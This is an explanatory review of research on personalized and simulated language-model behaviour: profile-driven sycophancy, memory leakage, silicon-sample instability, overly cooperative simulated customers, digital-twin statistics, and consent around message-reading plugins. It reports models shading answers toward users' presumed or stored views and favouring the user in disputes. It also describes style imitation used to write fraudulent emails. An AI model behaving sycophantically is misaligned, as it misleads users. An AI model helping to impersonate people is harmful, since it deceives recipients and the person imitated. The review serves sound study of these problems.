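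All 13 models shifted towards the views they associated with the profile. Kimi K2.5's furthest shifts to the right and left were 15.8 points apart, compared with 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Models that responded more to the profile tended to be less swayed by stated opinions, with a correlation of −0.76 between the two effects. Llama moved 10.3 points towards the stated opinions, while Kimi moved 5.2 points away from them. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have missed Kimi's large response to the profile.

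For some models, the profile outweighed what the user said. When a user whose profile label was "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi's comment still moved 6.9 points to the right. This resembles a digital twin that follows a demographic type rather than the person, except that here the user is in the conversation and has just expressed a view that contradicts the stereotype.

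The design partly explains the size of these effects. The profiles described each group's politics as well as its demographics, and the prompt told the model that it was writing an analysis for a user with that background. The students in Jain and colleagues' study never supplied such a profile. When models explained a government policy to them, the explanations reflected a student's views more closely only if the model could infer those views from the chats. Even then, the students' ratings rose by only about 0.25 to 0.5 on a four-point scale.

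Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that some call it sycophancy, while others call it steerability, a useful ability to adopt a community's perspective. Explaining a carbon tax in terms that matter to a conservative may help that person understand it, but leaving out the evidence in its favour would not. In Fu and colleagues' test, the share of comments that omitted one side's facts or arguments rose from 9 per cent to 20 per cent with a profile alone, and to 28 per cent with a stated opinion alone. Users who have given no opinion may be less likely to notice the omission, because they have no reason to expect a slanted answer.

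### Memories that don't belong in the answer

Suppose Ilse asks which travel pass her niece should buy, and the assistant recommends a bicycle because Ilse has one. Pulipaka and colleagues use the term cross-domain leakage for cases like this, where a memory about one subject improperly affects an answer about another. PersistBench has 200 tests of leakage, 200 of agreement with a user's stored beliefs, and 100 in which the model *should* use a memory. The table shows failure rates for some of the 18 models tested.

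| Model | Irrelevant memory leaks in | Agrees with stored belief | Fails to use relevant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Software searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these figures don't estimate everyday failure rates. The first two columns also count a test as failed if any of three replies went wrong. A model that fails 53 per cent of tests under that rule could be failing in as few as 22 per cent of individual replies. The figures are more useful for comparing models. GPT-4o leaked little but ignored relevant memories more than half the time, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 used relevant memories well and leaked only slightly more.

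The memories caused much of the leakage. When the researchers paired each question with memories from a different test, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level. *OP-Bench* (2026) attributes excessive personalization partly to retrieval software that returns a memory even when none is relevant, and partly to models that then give that memory too much attention.

People may disagree about how much personalization is excessive. One user might enjoy a cycling joke in a recipe, while another finds it intrusive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore has users choose between replies that use their memories in different ways, and uses their choices to estimate how much personalization they want.

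### Getting a model to disregard what it knows

Telling a model to ignore a detail often works badly. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, first tested this with decisions about other people, such as loan applicants. They compared each answer with the one the model gave when the text left out the person's race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the two answers differed by 3.85 in log odds on average. Telling the model not to discriminate raised the difference to 4.85, and telling it to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender raised it to 9.24. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they also changed answers for reasons unrelated to race or gender.

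In a second test, the user was one party in a dispute, such as a quarrel between roommates over washing up. The prompt always contained both sides of the story, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed places. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4.1's log odds of favouring a given side by 9.34 on average, enough to raise a probability from 1 to 99 per cent. When told not to be biased towards the user, the model overcorrected and favoured the other person.

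Showing the model an answer from a fresh copy of itself that didn't know which side was the user's worked better. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 79 per cent of cases, which greatly reduced the bias. But it did so more often when the verdict favoured the user (83 per cent) than when it didn't (76 per cent). The researchers also had to prepare the blind version themselves, because the models rarely asked for one in these disputes and often left out necessary information when they did.

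Blinding works when someone knows in advance which detail is irrelevant, but with a list of memories, software has to decide that for every question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories worded similarly enough to the question. The strictest setting removed nearly all the memories. Leakage fell from 50 per cent to zero and agreement with stored beliefs from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent. Having another language model choose the memories had smaller effects. It reduced leakage to 31 per cent and raised failures to use relevant memories from 19 to 27 per cent, but hardly affected agreement with stored beliefs. A filter for relevance will let through a belief that is relevant to the question but wrong.

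*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from having the model reason about what the user intends. This method fixed 80 per cent of the bad cases the researchers had seen in a large commercial assistant.

Sun and colleagues intervened inside the network. They trained a classifier to recognize, from a model's internal vectors, when a user's history was likely to distort a fact. If the estimated risk was high, the software subtracted the change that the history had made:

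h(corrected) = h(with history) − [h(with history) − h(without history)].

This restores the vector the model would have had without the history. When the risk is lower, the software makes a smaller adjustment. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, the combined method raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8 to 80.4 per cent, while accuracy on questions about the user barely changed, from 35.6 to 34.8 per cent.

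The method requires access to the model's internal vectors, so only the developer could add it to a commercial assistant. The test questions were also clearly divided into those that needed the user's history and those that didn't, but some questions need only part of it. If Ilse asks whether a painkiller is safe for her, the model has to use the information about her other medicines and ignore her opinion of doctors, and both may be in the same history.

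## Whether a study's conclusions survive a change of settings

Researchers who simulate a survey or a product test usually want a general finding, such as how strongly two attitudes go together or which of two designs customers prefer. They often use a *silicon sample*, a set of model-generated answers meant to stand in for those of human respondents. The sample depends on its *configuration*, the full set of choices made at the start: the model, the prompt format, the temperature, the amount of personal information and the way of asking. Lutz and colleagues found that the prompt format alone can change the answers, but a finding could still hold if the changes cancelled out.

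### The same 85 people under 252 configurations

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) started with 85 people who had completed two short questionnaires. One measured the belief that people generally get what they deserve. In the other, they rated their gut feelings towards Black and White Americans, and the score was the difference between the two ratings.

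Models then answered as each of these people. Cummins used nine models, four at two levels of reasoning effort and five at four temperatures, which makes 28 combinations. The prompt included a full demographic profile, only age and gender, or no demographic information. It presented the questions all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or individually. Together, these options gave 252 configurations.

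A researcher might want a silicon sample to rank people correctly, reproduce the spread of scores, or show how two attitudes are related. The table gives the results for each. For the spread, it shows the Wasserstein distance from the human scores, where 0 is a perfect match, and the range covering the middle 95 per cent of configurations.

| Criterion | Human benchmark | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
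| Order of people, just-world belief (rank correlation) | 1 is perfect | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Order of people, gut feelings (rank correlation) | 1 is perfect | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Spread of scores, just-world belief (distance) | 0.05 between two halves of the sample | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Spread of scores, gut feelings (distance) | 0.03 between two halves of the sample | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

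A researcher could have concluded that the two attitudes were closely related, unrelated or opposed, depending on the configuration. The most accurate estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, with full demographic information and one question at a time. With the other settings unchanged, the estimate was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher could not have told from these estimates which temperature to use.

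Configurations that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. Those that ranked people more accurately on just-world belief also tended to match the spread of its scores, but made slightly larger errors in the correlation between the questionnaires. Cummins writes that better ranking went with larger errors for both questionnaires, but the figure for gut feelings (0.10) is not distinguishable from zero. How well a configuration matched the spread on one questionnaire was almost unrelated to how well it did so on the other.

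The human benchmark is imprecise because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The silicon samples' estimates typically differed from the human benchmark by 0.26, so an average configuration did about as well as asking another 40 or so people. That favours silicon samples, but the choice of configuration still matters. Even at a temperature of 0, where there is little randomness between runs, the estimates covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78.

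The configuration that beat the human half-sample most often did so in 89 per cent of splits, and it gave the model no demographic information. A generic model can therefore come close to the right correlation without imitating any of the 85 people.

### A published result under 66 configurations

Cummins then reanalysed one of the best-known demonstrations of silicon samples, which Lisa Argyle and colleagues published in 2023. They had GPT-3 predict each of a person's answers in a 2016 American election survey from that person's other answers. The 11 items included age, church attendance and presidential vote. For each pair of items, they calculated Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The correlation between the simulated and human values was 0.72.

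To reduce costs, Cummins used 500 of the original respondents, about a fifth. The 66 configurations combined four newer models with different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three prompt formats (an interview, a narrative profile and a bullet list) and two amounts of personal information. Thirteen configurations gave too few usable answers because models refused to predict people's gender, age or race. In the other 53, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

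A few of these 53 configurations had very few complete respondents, and one had only six. But among those with at least 100, the range was still 0.23 to 0.78. When Cummins left out gender, age and race, all 66 configurations were usable and the range was wider, from 0.01 to 0.86.

The best configuration had a higher correlation than the original study (0.84 compared with 0.72), but its values of Cramér's V were off by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.05 in the original. None of the 53 configurations had an average error as low as the original's. The correlation only measures whether a model gets right which associations are stronger than others, so a model can score well on it while making all of them too strong.

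The best configuration used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with all the available personal information. In the first study, the same model and temperature with full demographic information gave worse estimates of the correlation between the two questionnaires than most other configurations did. A configuration that worked in one published study may therefore not work for a different question. Cummins found no advantage for newer models, though the newest ones tested were small versions of GPT-5 from August 2025.

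### The same accuracy from different answers

A summary figure can also stay the same while the answers behind it change. Guerra-Solano and Li measured this in a test of 41 personas and about 5,000 questions. They used 48 settings, which combined four persona wordings, four question formats and three temperatures.

Let Acc(p, s) be the percentage of questions that persona p answers correctly in setting s. The first measure is the expected difference in accuracy between two settings:

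I(accuracy) = average of |Acc(p, s) − Acc(p, t)| over all personas p and all pairs of settings s and t.

The next measure covers the kind of conclusion a study might report, such as which persona is best at a task. The researchers rank the personas by accuracy in each setting and calculate how much each persona's rank varies:

I(outcome) = average over personas of SD(rank of p) × average over settings of w(s).

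Here w(s) is the standard deviation of the personas' accuracies in setting s. It also serves as a weight when calculating SD(rank of p), so that a change of rank counts for less when all the personas score about the same. The last measure compares the sets of questions that a persona answers correctly:

I(questions) = 1 − average over personas of (number right in every setting / number right in at least one).

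All three measures would be 0 for a perfectly stable model. In the table, the first is in percentage points and the last is in per cent.

| Model | Mean accuracy | I(accuracy) | I(outcome) | I(questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% |
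| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% |

The accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B differed by an average of only 1.6 points between two settings, even though its I(questions) was about 53 per cent. To see how this can happen, suppose a model answers 74 of 100 questions correctly in each of two settings, but only 60 of them are the same questions. Its accuracy is the same in both, but it answered 88 questions correctly in at least one setting, so I(questions) is 1 − 60/88, or 32 per cent.

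The last measure also rises with the number of settings. For Qwen2.5 14B, it was 32 per cent with 12 settings, 48 per cent with 27, and 53 per cent with all 48.

For every model, the best and worst personas changed when Guerra-Solano and Li switched from one of the more stable settings to one of the less stable ones. Researchers who used only one setting to find the best persona for a task might therefore have named a different one if they had asked the questions differently. Question format mattered more than temperature, and results were less stable when the model had to explain its answer than when it gave the answer alone. But the more stable settings aren't always better. Qwen2.5 14B was more accurate in the less stable ones (74.5 per cent, compared with 72.8), probably because larger models benefit from writing out their reasoning.

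These models had 1 to 14 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the large models that most people use. Some of the instability had little to do with personas. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the software couldn't read 19 per cent of the answers and marked them wrong, and this share varied with the question format.

### Three models as the same customers

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* allows a comparison between much newer models. In several of its twelve product studies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash played the same simulated users. Some of these users gave instructions to a home or car assistant, and software checked whether the assistant had respected their preferences. The table shows percentage-point differences in how often the assistant did so.

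| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the home: users who want comfort, minus users who want the air conditioning on for less time | +37 | +38 | +45 |
| Keeping the bedroom comfortable: same comparison | +81 | +53 | +72 |
| Cancelling a stop on the fastest route: users who volunteer their preferences, minus users who wait to be asked | +18 | +44 | +36 |
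| Adding a breakfast stop while avoiding tolls: same comparison | +4 | −36 | +14 |

In the first three comparisons, the assistant served the same kind of user better whichever model played the user, though the size of the difference varied. The breakfast stop is the exception, because when Claude played the user, volunteering a preference made the assistant much less likely to respect it. The GPT runs also used a different provider for the assistant than the other two, so the model playing the user may not explain all of the variation.

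The size of the effect also varied when simulated clients judged an accountant's letter. Revising the terms on payment and liability raised acceptance from 0.25 to 28.75 per cent with GPT and from 11.5 to 20.75 per cent with Claude. Acceptance rose with both models, but the estimated benefit was about three times as large with GPT.

In a study of a service that inspects flats and used cars for distant buyers, two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, played the same 1,000 customers. With either version, more than 90 per cent of the customers who found the service relevant named distrust of the inspector as the main obstacle. But when Sol played the customers, at least 97 per cent found each of five services relevant, while with Luna the share ranged from 31 to 75 per cent. The company could reasonably act on the concern about trust, but it couldn't use either version to estimate the size of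 its market.

When models agree on a result, it is a better candidate for testing with real customers, but it may still be wrong. The models learned from similar text and may share the same errors, and the researchers had no human answers to check the results against. In one case, the persona descriptions also explain part of the agreement. In all three models, simulated pharmacists gave priority to drug compatibility when reviewing a patient for a clinical trial, but the researchers had included each profession's responsibilities and review criteria in the descriptions.

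### Simulated users who are too cooperative

Many models make the same error of playing unusually easy customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests, such as changing a flight, from a customer normally played by a language model. The researchers had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks, with the same agent, and compared them with 31 models.

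The simulated customers were more uniform and cooperative than the people. They tended to give all their details at once, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers, who also gave it higher ratings. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the scale's length.

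Zhou and colleagues combined six scores, each out of 100, into one index. Four cover behaviour, one covers the agent's success rate and one covers the ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when the researchers scored one group of people against another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within the GPT series. The index compares averages over many conversations, so it doesn't measure how well a model imitates any particular customer. The people in the study were also paid to play a role, and customers with their own money at stake might be harder to please.

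In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern on the shopping tasks from the same test, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too weak on the hardest ones. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company relying on simulations could miss problems that mainly affect those customers.

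Better persona descriptions can make simulated customers more realistic. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates such descriptions, based on how closely the resulting conversations resembled real ones. The descriptions it produced included instructions such as to answer only one question at a time or to leave the order number out of the first message. Readers judged these simulated customers to be human in 80.4 per cent of cases, compared with 80.0 per cent for real people and 46.5 per cent for the default simulator.

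The researchers also trained one agent partly on conversations with the new customers and another only on conversations with the default ones. In 239 live chats with people, the first agent completed 36.4 per cent of tasks and the second 29.5 per cent. If each agent had about half the chats, the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the evidence that training on the new customers helped is weaker than the evidence that they seemed human.

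### Choosing the settings in advance and reporting the alternatives

Researchers who try many configurations can keep the one that gives the result they hoped for, even without meaning to. Cummins recommends that they decide beforehand what the silicon sample is for, which human data they will compare it with and which criterion it has to meet, and that they ideally register this plan publicly. A plan prevents them from picking a configuration after seeing the results, but the configuration they commit to may still be bad.

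Cummins also recommends reporting the results of every reasonable configuration, arranged from lowest to highest in a specification curve, so readers can see whether a conclusion holds across most configurations. Neither the curve nor an average of the results shows which result is correct. The correlation between the two questionnaires averaged 0.21 across all configurations, close to the 0.26 found in humans, but researchers could not have known it was close without the human data.

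If some human data are available, researchers can choose a configuration on one half of the people and test it on the other. Cummins tried this with both studies. In the first, the best configuration missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose it and by 0.381 in the other half. In the second, its correlation with the human pattern was 0.88 in the half used to choose it and 0.80 in the other. The first study had about 42 people in each half and the second had 250, so chance probably affected the first choice more.

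### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Human answers can also correct the estimate directly, whichever configuration produced it. Suppose a city wants to know what share of residents support a road charge. It has digital twins of 10,000 residents, and on average they put support at 0.62. The city then asks 100 other residents, chosen at random, who also have twins. Support is 0.56 among these people and 0.64 among their twins, so the twins overstate it by 0.08. Subtracting the error gives

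0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

The estimate is slightly below the 0.56 that the 100 residents reported. Their twins were slightly more favourable than the other twins (0.64 against 0.62), which suggests that these residents were slightly more favourable than the city as a whole.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. It works even if the twins are badly biased, as long as the people asked are a random sample of the same population. If another configuration had put support at 0.40 among the 10,000 twins and 0.42 among the twins of the 100 people asked, it would have understated those people's support by 0.14, and the corrected estimate would again be 0.54. With real data the two estimates would rarely match exactly, but the correction removes the bias that each configuration adds to the average.

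An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use a version of the formula in which a weight λ between 0 and 1 controls how much the twins count:

estimate = λ · (average of the other twins) + average of (person's answer − λ · twin's answer) among the people asked.

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above. Setting λ = 0 removes the twins from the estimate, which is then the average of the 100 human answers, with a standard error of about 0.05.

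The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between people's answers and those of their own twins. If ρ is 0.2 and the two sets of answers vary equally, giving the twins full weight raises the standard error to about 0.063, so the city would have done better to ignore them. The best weight, about 0.2, lowers the standard error only to 0.049. If ρ were 0.7, the best weight would lower it to about 0.036.

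### When the correction saves human measurement

With n people asked and N other twins, the largest possible reduction in variance is

ρ² / (1 + n/N),

which is close to ρ² when twins are plentiful. At the correlation of about 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for their twins, it is 4 per cent. A study that needed 1,000 people would still need about 960. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because ρ² is the limit even with an unlimited supply.

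Suppose researchers planned to ask N₀ people but reached only n. Twins can make up the missing precision only if

ρ² > 1 − n/N₀.

Replacing a tenth of the people requires a correlation above 0.32, and replacing half requires one above 0.71.

In an experiment, the correlation has to hold among people in the same condition. For example, half the participants might read that a treatment will save 200 of 600 people, while the other half read that 400 will die. A twin may respond to the wording as people usually do, which helps reproduce the average effect but doesn't help predict who will be more willing to choose the treatment than others who read the same words.

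Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 classic experiments, using Toubia and colleagues' survey-based twins of 2,058 people. The median correlation between twins' and people's responses within conditions was 0.028. In the framing experiment, which compares two wordings of the same choice, the average effect was similar for twins (0.94 standard deviations) and people (0.76), but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect was close to zero and in the wrong direction. Even that correlation could reduce the variance by at most 6.7 per cent.

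The researchers then simulated a study that had reached only 90 per cent of its intended participants. At the original sample sizes, the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 attempts for any of the 12 experiments. With a target of just 128 people, of whom 114 were reached, they appeared to make it up in 17.8 per cent of attempts for the most favourable experiment. But doing so required a correlation of 0.33, and the correlation in the full data was 0.26, so those attempts probably overestimated the correlation by chance.

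These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and many of the experiments had little to do with what the twins knew about each person. Wang and colleagues therefore tried six models, including GPT-5.4, on a survey in which Democrats and Republicans estimated how prejudiced the other party was against them. The prompts included each person's party, which clearly matters for this question. The correlations were higher, up to 0.22 on average for GPT-5.4, but the largest reduction in variance was only 6.9 per cent. That reduction came from setting the weight with the full human sample, which researchers who want to use fewer participants wouldn't have. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight from the smaller samples, using the twins often made the result less precise.

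Human answers were much better at removing bias. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of how far each party exaggerated the other's prejudice were off by 47 points on average. Correcting them with 25 people's answers reduced the error to 15 points, and using 500 reduced it to 3.5. Much of that improvement came from the human answers, since the benchmark was the full human sample of 1,056. For Llama 4 Scout, the error stayed near 30 points however many answers were added. The researchers applied a correction from one group of people to twins of another, and the model's errors may have differed between the two groups.

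A research team can't know the correlation for a new question without asking some people, and small pilot studies estimate it imprecisely. With 50 people, the standard error is about 0.13. The team would need about a thousand people to distinguish a correlation of 0.26, which is too low for the team to replace a tenth of the participants, from one of 0.32, which is just high enough.

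## Products that speak for their users, and the consent they need

Companies now offer assistants that write and send messages in a user's name. They also offer simulated customers that answer surveys in place of real ones. Both can use the words or data of people who never consented.

### Assistants with access to private messages

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that connects ChatGPT to the Messages app on Macs. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports that the plugin can search old conversations, summarize group chats, and draft and send replies. The user has to install it and approve several permissions, including Full Disk Access, which gives ChatGPT access to other programs' files. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, ChatGPT asks for approval before sending a message unless the user lets it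 send messages automatically.

The Apple Messages plugin comes with every ChatGPT plan, as iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) notes, but works only in OpenAI's agent products, not in ordinary chats. Apple's part in developing it is unknown, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026). In October, OpenAI added plugins for Apple's iCloud mail and calendar.

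Anthropic lists a plugin that instead lets people reach its programming assistant, Claude Code, by text message. The plugin reads the message database on the user's Mac and sends Claude's replies through Apple's software. The user decides which contacts may use it.

Neither plugin is sold as a digital twin. Sataua does not report that OpenAI claims ChatGPT's drafts sound like the user, or that anyone has tested whether they do. But a model that can search years of someone's messages already has much of what Wellyanto and colleagues needed to imitate their lead author. Collecting his messages from six platforms was laborious, whereas the plugin makes one archive of messages searchable within minutes.

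Other companies sell imitation openly. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, mention HereAfter AI, which makes interactive bots meant to resemble people who have died, such as a user's parent. They cite no measurements of how closely the bots resemble these people.

### Criticism of the Messages plugin

Only the user approves the plugin, although other people wrote the other side of each conversation. Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed, compared it to spyware and pointed out that his contacts would never know he had installed it. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thought the comparison was a little too strong because the feature is off by default, but he agreed that it carries significant risk.

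The plugin doesn't break Apple's end-to-end encryption, which protects a message on its way between devices, because ChatGPT reads the message after it has arrived. Walsh worries that a copy on OpenAI's servers would give hackers or governments a second place to look for it. OpenAI says that installing the plugin uploads nothing, that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, and that it saves these conversations on the Mac by default. If the user chooses cloud storage, however, the messages in a conversation are stored there too and may be used in ChatGPT's saved memories. Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that OpenAI processes what users discuss with ChatGPT, which is a separate matter from where the conversation is stored.

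The risk is greater for people with a duty of confidentiality. Holland & Hart's *Is AI reading your attorney client text message* advises lawyers to keep approval on for every message and to avoid texting about highly sensitive matters.

The Foundation regards the problem as mainly one of trust between people, since a friend could always take screenshots of your messages and store them anywhere, even if you both used an encrypted app such as Signal. Walsh answers that a screenshot betrays a confidence but doesn't bring a third party into the conversation. Both points seem to me to understate the difference in scale, because someone who takes a screenshot has read that message and decided to share it, while a search can pass on messages the user has long forgotten.

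### Simulated customers

Simile, the best-funded seller of simulated respondents, grew out of the Stanford research on twins built from interviews. Investors valued the company at $2 billion in July 2026, according to *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. CVS Health, an American pharmacy company, used its "agentic twins" of 400,000 people to study how to get patients to take their medicine.

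Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and has since added data on a few million others from Gallup and other partners. Most of the 400,000 twins are presumably based on much less than a two-hour interview. If so, tests of twins built from full interviews wouldn't show how accurate these are.

Simile's head of product puts its accuracy at 85 to 99 per cent, depending on the scenario and the population. The Next Web's *To find out what customers think, this $2bn startup asks their AI* (2026) notes that these are the company's own figures. Simile's home page calls its platform based on Gallup's panel "empirically validated" but gives no accuracy figures.

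Such percentages mean little unless the reader knows how they were calculated. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a version of the paper by Peng and colleagues, cites an average accuracy of 72 per cent for Toubia and colleagues' survey-based twins. People repeated their own answers with about 82 per cent accuracy, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a "relative accuracy" of 88 per cent. Neither the 72 nor the 88 per cent shows that the twins captured what distinguishes one person from another, since a generic model can score nearly as well.

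Gallup is testing Simile's method independently. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, describes agents built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. Early results, particularly on questions related to the interviews, were close enough to human answers for Gallup to continue, but the article gives no figures. Gallup says it won't use simulated answers for its published population estimates. It plans to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics and as the agents' information goes out of date.

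StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study* advertises twins of more than 100 million American adults, built from their observed behaviour. It claims an average error of 3.3 percentage points and says this matches the accuracy of a probability panel (one recruited by random sampling), but its own comparison gives such panels an error of 1 to 3 points.

A less favourable test comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, took 1,000 people from census records, used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict their politics, and had GPT-5.4 answer 16 questions for each. The average error was 6.6 points. It was about 2 points for presidential approval and voting intention, but 12.8 for awareness of recent events in Venezuela. The average error was larger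 among Democrats alone, at 13.8 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the national figure. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 hardly reduced the error.

Verasight's result shows that a good score on familiar questions is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones, and companies usually pay for simulated customers to answer new questions. The result doesn't refute Simile's figures, because Verasight tested its own system, whose simulated people weren't based on interviews.

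### One man's archive and 2,949 other people

Imitating one person can involve using messages from thousands of others. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used held messages exchanged with 2,949 people between 2013 and 2024. These people, who included friends, colleagues and former partners, wrote about three fifths of the messages and had not explicitly consented. Asking them all would have been difficult because half of the conversations contained five messages or fewer and some of the author's close friends had died.

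The researchers instead limited who could see the messages and how they were used. Only the lead author saw the originals, which stayed on his device. He removed sensitive conversations by hand and replaced names with codes before uploading the rest to Google's cloud service. The model retrieved passages from the messages but was never trained on them, and a facilitator watched every game for leaks. These precautions reduce the risk of exposure, but they don't amount to consent, and a friend's account of an illness may identify her even without her name.

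Shi and colleagues were stricter and trained their models only on conversations with partners who had consented. This is practical for learning someone's style, because conversations with a few regular correspondents can contain thousands of that person's replies, but a twin built this way would have less information about the rest of the person's life.

Wellyanto and colleagues explain the objection to using such archives with Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity. People share information under the norms of a particular setting, and their consent doesn't extend to a setting with different norms. Suppose a colleague texts Ilse, the invented nurse, that she is getting divorced. The colleague expects Ilse to read the message and perhaps to mention it at home. The colleague doesn't expect Ilse to connect her messages to an assistant, where an AI company could process the text,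 keep it under its own retention rules or hand it over to a court.

The natural reply is that Ilse received the message and may use her own correspondence. People reread old letters and show them to friends, and nobody expects Ilse to ask permission before searching her inbox. European data protection law partly fits this view, because its "household exemption" exempts private individuals' handling of their own correspondence. But Wellyanto and colleagues point out that an exemption is not the same as permission, and that this one probably wouldn't cover a research project like theirs.

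The strength of the reply depends on what Ilse does with the messages. Searching them for the date of a dinner is close to rereading them, but a twin that answers other people for her could reveal the divorce to someone who was never supposed to know about it.

The archive may also contain enough of the colleague's writing to imitate *her*. The longest conversation in Wellyanto and colleagues' archive had 10,004 messages. If one other person wrote a quarter of them, that would be five times the 500 examples Shi and colleagues used to train their smallest model. A right to use one's own correspondence seems a poor justification for imitating the other people in it.

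Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging platforms to manage consent, because a platform can notify the other person, let them refuse for a particular conversation and let them withdraw permission later. Such controls can't restrict OpenAI's plugin, because it reads a copy of the messages on the user's Mac. The researchers leave open whether access should be allowed unless someone objects or forbidden until everyone agrees. Requiring everyone's agreement would make many old archives unusable, since nobody can now reach all the people in them.

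Survey participants give consent, but their digital twins can later answer questions the participants were never asked. Someone might happily spend two hours talking about work and health but still object to a company asking their twin about abortion. StatSocial describes its twins as anonymized, but removing names does not mean that the people behind the data agreed to its use.

Users also need control over their own twins, because agreeing to have one doesn't mean agreeing to everything it sends. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest letting a twin act alone only in low-stakes matters and requiring the user's approval for contracts or payments. Separate software would have to enforce this, because people can get a model to disregard the instructions in its prompt. It is also unsettled who would be responsible if a twin published something defamatory.

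### Imitation without permission

An impersonator needs little money and no cooperation from the person being imitated. Shi and colleagues' computing costs were under five dollars. Iofinova and colleagues used the method behind the email assistant Panza to imitate two people whose messages are in a public collection of company emails. The models wrote false confessions and requests for money in each person's style. A model of that size takes about 20 seconds to write a 200-word email on an ordinary laptop.

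A fraudulent message written in someone else's name harms both the recipient and the supposed sender. Sometimes the supposed sender is the main target, as when an acquaintance with a grudge sends a resignation letter in someone's name. Gupta and Ishihara add that people could face public criticism for disinformation they never wrote. Imitation can also deceive when the imitated person agrees to it, for example when a student has a model write coursework in the student's own style.

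Iofinova and colleagues argue that this is harder to police than most misuse of AI. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with a company, and many emails and posts are too short for software to analyse statistically. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, even if the user doesn't intend it to. They propose restricting who can download models, marking the weights so that each downloaded copy can be identified, and doing more safety training, though none of these measures would affect the copies people already have.

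They also gave five models four requests, such as a plea to a friend for an urgent loan through an unfamiliar website. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku provided meaningful safeguards, but the test was small and the models are now old. The requests also included an angry resignation and an affectionate letter to parents about a new business, which many people could send honestly. Refusing all such requests would make an assistant less useful without stopping a determined impersonator.

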